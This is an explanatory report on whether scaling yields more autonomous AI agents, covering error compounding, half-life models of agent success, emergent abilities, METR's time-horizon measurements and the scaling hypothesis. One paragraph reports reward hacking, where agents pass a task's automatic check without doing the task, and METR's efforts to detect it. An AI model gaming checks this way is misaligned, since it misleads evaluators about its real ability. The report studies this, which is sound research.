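The extra video mainly helped the robot cope with changed conditions. Each tenfold increase between 100 and 50,000 hours raised success under those conditions by about 8 or 9 percentage points, while success under the original conditions stayed between 87% and 89%. The team picked the best version of each model separately for each kind of test, which may have inflated the scores slightly.

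More pretraining also reduced the need for robot demonstrations. In a related experiment, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video and then trained on 25 demonstrations per task did better in changed surroundings than one given 500 hours and 50 demonstrations per task.

The team also compared two series of growing data sets, one that added new tasks and places as it grew and one that covered the full range from the start. Success rose more steeply in the first series. Both series ended with the same 5,000 hours of data, so the steeper rise mostly reflects a lower starting point. The first series' initial 100 hours covered only 62 tasks, compared with 2,288 in the second. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that variety helps more than repetition.

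More data also helped physical robots on tasks they had not been trained on, though their success rates were much lower. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 such tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%.

### The case for practice in simulation

One remedy for accumulating mistakes is DAgger, a method in which people show the robot what to do in the situations its own behaviour leads to. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that people cannot keep doing this for every new task, and that robotics will follow the path of language models, from large-scale imitation to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning directly addresses the gap between prediction and success, because the robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes, including ones that no demonstrator made.

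RL needs many attempts, which are slow and sometimes destructive on a physical robot. Vedder expects the winning approach to be "real to sim to real", in which developers copy real situations into a conventional simulator, train the model there and return it to the real robot. In a simulator, a program can also check whether the robot has finished the task, much as a unit test checks code.

GEN-1 offers some evidence that practice can improve a robot model in ways that imitation cannot. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. Generalist says it can work faster than the people in its demonstrations, partly because it learns from experience. But the company combined RL with other techniques and doesn't report how much RL contributed on its own.

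Simulators may not yet be accurate enough for many household tasks. GAUGE, which topicqueue describes, compared three physics engines with measurements of real movements in 14 families of tasks. No engine was accurate on all 14, and the largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape. A robot that practised folding towels in such a simulator might learn movements that fail on real cloth.

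Practice on physical robots avoids that problem but needs another way to judge success. RynnValue, which topicqueue also describes, learns to estimate how much time remains in a task, using only the timestamps of recordings. With these estimates as the reward, the success rate on real robots rose from 52.5% to 72.5%.

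## Why would better predictions let an agent finish longer tasks?

Small mistakes can build up in any agent that acts step by step, as they do when a robot drifts away from its demonstrations. The main reason to expect scaling to produce more autonomy is that an agent that makes fewer mistakes can finish longer tasks. If one error ruins a task, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks an agent can finish, even when errors are already so rare that a short test would hardly show the improvement. However, this argument depends on several assumptions, and experiments with language models contradict some of them.

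### From steps to tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. It then completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. Setting p^n to 0.5 gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

For another success rate, such as 80%, that rate replaces 0.5. The table gives the results to the nearest step.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
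|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Doubling n₅₀ from 69 steps to 138 requires raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, and doubling it again to 277 requires raising accuracy to only 99.75%, so each doubling needs about half the gain of the one before.

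The link to scaling laws follows in two lines. Write ε for the error per step, 1 − p. When ε is small, ln p is close to −ε, so n₅₀ is about 0.69/ε. If the error falls with compute C as ε = kC^(−a), where k and a are constants, then

n₅₀ ≈ (0.69/k) × C^a

Task length then grows as a power law in compute, with the same exponent, a, as the fall in error. If compute doubles at regular intervals, task length does too, but each doubling takes 1/a times as long.

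The derivation explains why task length could grow exponentially, but the rate depends on a, which the derivation doesn't predict. If a were one sixth, like the compute exponent for the reducible loss of text, doubling the task length would take 64 times as much compute, or three years if compute quadrupled every year. In 2025 the research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks agents could finish was doubling about every seven months. For the same growth in compute to produce that rate alone, a would have to be about 0.86. So either errors per step fall much faster than the loss does, or much of the growth came from something else, such as better training methods.

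### What the derivation assumes

The formula treats errors as independent, so an agent is no more likely to fail after a mistake than before one. It also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, though recovery can matter as much as accuracy. If repairs take no extra steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors gets as far as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed attempts by GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

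The steps also have to be equally hard. If an agent is 99.9% accurate on each of 100 steps and 50% accurate on one more, it completes the task only 45% of the time. Perfecting the 100 easy steps would raise this to 50%.

Finally, the error per step has to keep falling towards zero. If 0.1% of steps went wrong however much compute a developer used, the 50% length could never exceed 693 steps. Text has an irreducible loss, but that does not necessarily mean the error per step has a minimum above zero. Text is unpredictable partly because many continuations are acceptable, and an agent needs to find only one. This also means that a model's loss does not directly measure its error per step.

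### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of this model that uses time instead of steps. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute of that human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

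S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. T₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

This curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable constant. It implies that an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks up to about a third as long as T₅₀, and 99% only on tasks up to about a seventieth as long. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T₅₀ of 59 minutes, so the curve predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the task length for 80% success is a quarter to a sixth of T₅₀, which is shorter than a constant risk predicts.

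People's success rates departed further from the curve. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk of failure would then imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figures may mix people of different ability.

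In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second constant, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The half-life model is the special case k = 1. If k is below 1, the risk per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer. The estimated k was around 0.6 for the models, with every model below 1, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies the formula to three imaginary workers who all have a T₅₀ of one hour.

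| Task length | k = 1 (constant risk) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k implies more success on very long tasks but less reliability on short ones. As models improved, k barely changed, and progress came from a lower risk of failure at every task length. Ord also warns that the task length at which agents are 99% reliable is very uncertain. The Weibull curve gives a length one twentieth of the one METR's curve gives, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

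### Does the risk really fall during a task?

A success curve can flatten even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent has 99.9% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. The average is 99%, which would give a success rate of 13% at 200 steps if all tasks were alike. The actual rate is 42%, and nearly all of the successes are on the easier tasks. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind can't rule it out. Even a precisely measured Weibull curve or METR's curve is compatible with a risk of failure that rises during each task.

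Repeated attempts at the same task give more evidence about whether the risk changes as the task goes on. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. If the risk rises, both short attempts should succeed more often than the long one. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no sign of a falling risk. The older of two data sets suggested a rising risk for all five leading models. The evidence for a rising risk was weaker in the newer one, and disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed.

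Even this method assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, so Zhao tested whether that kind of assumption holds. Models worked through a chain of small sums, each using the previous result. The first 24 steps were identical in the 24-step and 48-step versions. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, got all 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

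The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the effect on the first model and about half of the effect on the second. For Qwen3-8B, these lists added only 144 tokens. When Zhao restarted the chain at step 25 with the correct value, the error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. Splitting a long job into short ones may therefore help, if someone or something can check each result.

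In these experiments, p falls as n grows, which makes long tasks harder than the formula p^n implies. The formula can still describe the overall shape of the decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves on 10,664 attempts by various models, and p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. The task's structure affected the rate of decline almost as much as the model did.

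### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues studied the source of such declines using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result, but the model started close to 100%, so its accuracy must have dropped.

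Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, although each model family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law. This supports the argument from scaling. The smaller models could already do a single step, so the extra parameters made that step more reliable.

To find out why accuracy dropped, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a flawless record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate because the record was long. When the team inserted wrong totals, all of these models became less accurate, and accuracy fell further with more errors. The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it had, so inherited mistakes cannot explain this drop. A more likely explanation is that a model trained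 to produce the most probable continuation will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. The team calls this self-conditioning, and larger models were just as prone to it.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for success instead of a likely continuation. The record also leaves out their earlier reasoning, which may help them approach each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Training and running models differently removed this obstacle, which making them larger would not have done.

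Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up the numbers for more than about six words with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These figures may overstate how many dependent steps a model can carry out, because the numbers can be added in any order. Even with reasoning, not all steps are independent. Both of Zhao's models used reasoning, and both still did worse on the same steps when the task was longer.

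### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

The formula p^n is also relevant to an older dispute about whether anyone can forecast what larger models will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then suddenly did much better, and they called such abilities emergent. If many abilities arrive this way, they are hard to predict from a smooth scaling law for loss.

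In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps may come from the choice of metric. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises their argument with the function x^n, which can stay close to zero and then shoot up while x rises steadily. A test that accepts only a completely correct answer behaves in this way:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that 10 tokens are all right | Chance that 100 tokens are all right |
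|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* adds that measures such as the probability of each token improve smoothly where the score for exact answers jumps. For agents, however, a strict measure that counts only fully correct results is often the one that matters, because a person who needs a 100-step job done gains little from 90 correct steps. An agent's usefulness can therefore jump even if its underlying skill grew steadily, and measuring accuracy per step can help predict that jump.

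The choice of metric probably does not explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already found three tasks on which the jump remained when the scoring gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, objects to some of the smooth measures because a model can improve its score on a multiple-choice test by learning how often each option is right, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues still saw tipping points with continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps disappear, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic.

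Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), instead define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would connect abilities to scaling laws, since developers can forecast the loss. But to predict an ability, they would also need to know the loss at which it appears, which they can usually measure only after some model has reached that loss.

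### Can general ability predict an agent's score?

Some jumps may appear only because researchers tested too few models. With five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore collected results for 77 public models from 21 families.

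Some families get more ability from the same compute than others, so the team used general ability as the input instead. They took scores from standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and looked for combinations of scores that rise and fall together. A single overall score accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three scores accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the overall score rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Their formula for performance P on a new task is

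P = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three general scores, σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and the other constants come from the fit.

The team tested the formula on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They fitted it to weaker models and could often predict where performance would rise sharply, even when those models scored only slightly above chance. The forecasts they published in May 2024 also held for later models, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

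They also tested the formula on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, leaving the best tenth of models out of the fit. The formula accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and it gave programming ability a large weight. This is strong evidence that agentic capability grows together with general ability, though it comes from very few held-out models. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the prediction for GPT-4 used GPT-4's own results on the standard tests, so nobody could have made it before the model existed.

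Forecasting a future model's performance requires first extrapolating its general ability, for example from compute or release dates. A 2025 forecast did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. It predicted that by early 2026 agents would solve about 55% of them with basic prompting and tools, and about 85% with more effort put into both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, close to the higher figure. The median forecast from the 421 people in the survey it analysed was 88%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 62% and the result was 82%, so an accurate forecast on one benchmark is little evidence that a forecast on another will be accurate.

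The comparison for SWE-bench Verified is also less reliable than it looks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark because material from it had increasingly entered models' training data. It also reported an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or about one in six of all the problems, had tests that reject some correct solutions. Some of the 80.9% may therefore reflect memorization, and faulty tests may explain some of the shortfall from 85%.

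## How fast has the length of tasks that agents can finish grown?

A fixed set of problems such as SWE-bench Verified becomes less useful as a test once agents can solve most of them, but a time horizon can keep rising as long as researchers can find longer tasks. METR found that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and in its latest update it estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizons of individual models are uncertain, often by a factor of two, but the rate of growth has changed little when others reanalysed the data. The trend is over calendar time, so it is not a scaling law, and more compute may explain only a small part of it.

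### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes people, using a procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program can check the result of each task. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates its length.

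Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. It adjusts this setup on a small separate set of tasks before running the main set. The agent attempts every task in the main set six times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t is

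S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer chooses the h and β that best match the agent's passes and fails. The table shows the curve for an imaginary agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
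| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours on every attempt, another third on no attempt, and the rest on some attempts. The people METR timed were also new to the work, so someone who already knew the project might need much less than two hours for a task that took them two hours.

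### From seven months to less than four

METR explains in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it measured task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The seven-month doubling time comes from that first study. By August, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time had been around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025.

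In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as before. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, using mostly the same models. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

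METR published its next revision in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

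The table combines that figure with METR's January estimates and its later one for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
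| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | not given |

The January estimates may be slightly too high for the newer models, because METR's March correction of a statistical mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from a different set of tasks. METR had needed a new set since at least May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

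### Work that is hard to check

The November update also included work that requires judgment, and agents did much worse at it. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, connects these results with reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply without a quick automatic check. For example, it may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right.

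Other measurements show the same divide. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two led its general index of AI ability. METR had also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

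In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the gap between METR's chart and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on the length of tasks that AI completes in their own work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace real work would lag the chart by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. The comparison is indirect, since it converts general ability scores into horizons that METR has not measured, but it is still a good reason not to interpret a one-week horizon as the ability to do an employee's job for a week.

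### How uncertain are the horizons?

Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating how long the tasks take humans. METR counts only successful human attempts and treats the resulting averages as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with these simplifications removed or varied. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

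The doubling time is stable because it depends on ratios between horizons. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but GPT-5's would still be about 60 times GPT-4's. Only an error that changes with task length can alter the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, which would cause such an error. METR's figures would then understate how long the long tasks take a typical professional, and true growth would be faster than measured.

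The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version. In March, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than estimated, and correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

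Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's horizon a lot. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine learning research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve sloped gently to fit occasional failures on easy tasks, and a gentle slope also predicts more success on very long ones. Conversely, a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on hard tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations, because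 the curve has only two constants, too few to fit both ends separately.

An agent may pass a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such attempts with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide which scores to change. In January, METR also revised or removed several tasks, some because they were easy to pass this way. A model's horizon therefore depends partly on what the reviewers count as reward hacking, especially where there are few other tasks of similar length.

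Using time horizons to measure progress also means assuming that longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

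Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' rescaled general ability instead, the points were almost identical to METR's. The flat stretch can't explain the latest growth, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it. Between that model and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 12 in just under a year, doubling about every three months. But the older set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and there may be other flat or steep stretches among those, so the step from one week to two may be larger or smaller than the step from one hour to two.

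The past trend also doesn't establish how task length will grow in the future. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different growth curves fit the January 2026 data equally well and then diverge sharply.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had made the 2020 forecast based on the size of the human brain, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have accelerated, and gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

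Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, but warned that the new estimate was very imprecise (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is about two thirds above Cotra's median and roughly at the top of the central range. The comparison is approximate because the tasks changed.

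The error came mainly from the choice of trend. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published the 131-day doubling time for models released since 2023. Extending that rate from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives a little over 40 hours. The shorter, more recent trend gave the better forecast this time, although it was based on fewer models.

### Other kinds of task

METR has found similar exponential growth outside software, but from very different starting points. In its 2025 comparison, agents had much shorter horizons when they operated a computer through its screen, and the horizon for self-driving cars grew more slowly than those in other domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

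The comparison is weaker evidence of a general trend than the number of domains suggests. Many of the human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, as a critic points out on Transformer, a news site about AI. Developers also train their models heavily for these benchmarks, so similar growth in several of them may have a common cause.

In some areas, human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time barely predicted success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the connection is that weak, a model's horizon has little meaning, because the model is about as likely to fail a short task as a long one. The method works better in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to a well-known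 collection of problems that people solve by writing programs. METR's curve and a half-life curve like Ord's ranked the models in much the same order.

### How much of the growth could come from compute?

METR's fit uses only task lengths and whether each attempt passed or failed. METR adds release dates later, when it plots the horizons, and does not use compute at all. Testing whether compute could produce the trend therefore requires a separate assumption about how the two are related.

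In the simple model of step errors, task length grows as C^a, where a is the exponent at which errors fall with compute C. The exponent needed to explain the trend through compute alone is then

a = (doublings of task length per year) / (doublings of compute per year)

Suppose compute doubles twice a year. The table gives the exponent each of METR's estimates would then require. The last two columns show how much of the growth, measured in doublings, compute would account for if the exponent were one sixth, as it is for the reducible loss of text, or one half.

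| Doubling time | Growth in task length per year | Exponent required | Compute's share if a = 1/6 | Compute's share if a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.86 | 19% | 58% |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 1.40 | 12% | 36% |
| 3.6 months | 10.1 times | 1.67 | 10% | 30% |

At the latest rate, tasks become about ten times as long each year. If task length grows as the one-sixth power of compute, quadrupling compute would make tasks only 26% longer, and other improvements would have to make them about eight times as long again. For compute alone to produce the tenfold increase, it would have to grow about a millionfold every year.

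These shares are rough because nobody has measured the exponent for errors per step in real tasks, and it may be well above one sixth. Faster growth in compute would also narrow the gap, but not close it. Even if compute grew tenfold a year, matching the latest trend would require an exponent of 1, six times the figure for text.

The other inputs include better training methods, more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, longer reasoning and better tools. AI may also be speeding up the research itself, a possibility that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines. Because these inputs and compute all increased over the same years, a line fitted to release dates cannot separate their effects. A forecaster could estimate the effect of compute growing half as fast from a scaling law, but not from METR's trend.

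## Can scaling alone produce more autonomous systems?

METR's trend shows agents finishing longer and longer tasks, but not how much of this comes from extra compute. The claim that scaling will keep producing more autonomous systems therefore needs further support. The strong version, that developers only have to make today's systems larger, does not fit what has happened since 2024. A weaker version is that scaling is enough when combined with known ideas and ordinary engineering. This fits the record well in software and mathematics, but is unproven elsewhere.

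### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. In many domains, performance improves smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters.
2. The improvement carries over to tasks with many steps.
3. Developers will keep adding these inputs.
4. Known training methods can reach the tasks that matter.
5. Therefore, AI systems will become more autonomous without a new breakthrough.

The first premise has the most evidence, though much of it concerns prediction error. The second holds best for software that a program can test, and the third depends on money, electricity and data. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, especially for work that no program can check and for robotics, where Potter considers data supply a key problem.

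In the strong version, "known training methods" means a single algorithm, such as next-token prediction, applied at a larger scale. The weak version includes all published methods and the engineering needed to combine them. Adding reinforcement learning to a language model therefore counts against the strong version but not the weak one. The weak version is hard to refute because almost any advance looks like a combination of known ideas in hindsight. A fairer test is whether someone proposed the combination before it worked.

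### From a historical lesson to a forecast

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, provided the argument's historical basis in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

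Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" is about which kinds of method last, so it doesn't show that current methods are sufficient. In each of his examples, someone had to find a method that could use the extra computation, and Sutton calls the result "breakthrough progress". The essay also covers only cases in which general methods succeeded, so it doesn't show how many other general methods used a great deal of compute and failed.

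Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, made the stronger claim after OpenAI released GPT-3. On what Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. (Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis" is a different idea, attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.)

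Gwern argues that the last small improvements in prediction require the most understanding. A model first learns letter frequencies, then words, then grammar. Always choosing the right pronoun for a person in a story, instead of guessing, lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt, lowers it by even less. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to get all of these right.

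Gwern admitted that this had once seemed like a magic trick, since learning such things might take more text than exists or impossibly large networks. GPT-3's steady improvement was the evidence that it might not. Gwern then used Kaplan's law to estimate that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. Nobody knew, Gwern said, what abilities this would bring, which leaves a gap between the first premise and the second.

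The same essay described a more elaborate hypothetical system, an agent built around a much larger model of text, video and robot data and trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, including coding. According to a note added in 2025, this is roughly what happened. That outcome supports the weak version, because such an agent is much more than a larger GPT-3.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, used these ideas to forecast AI progress in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of the series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, together increasing "effective compute" tenfold a year. The forecast also relied on "unhobbling", which means removing obvious limits on how a model can use its abilities, for example by letting it write out its reasoning, giving it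 tools and training it on human feedback. From these trends, Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

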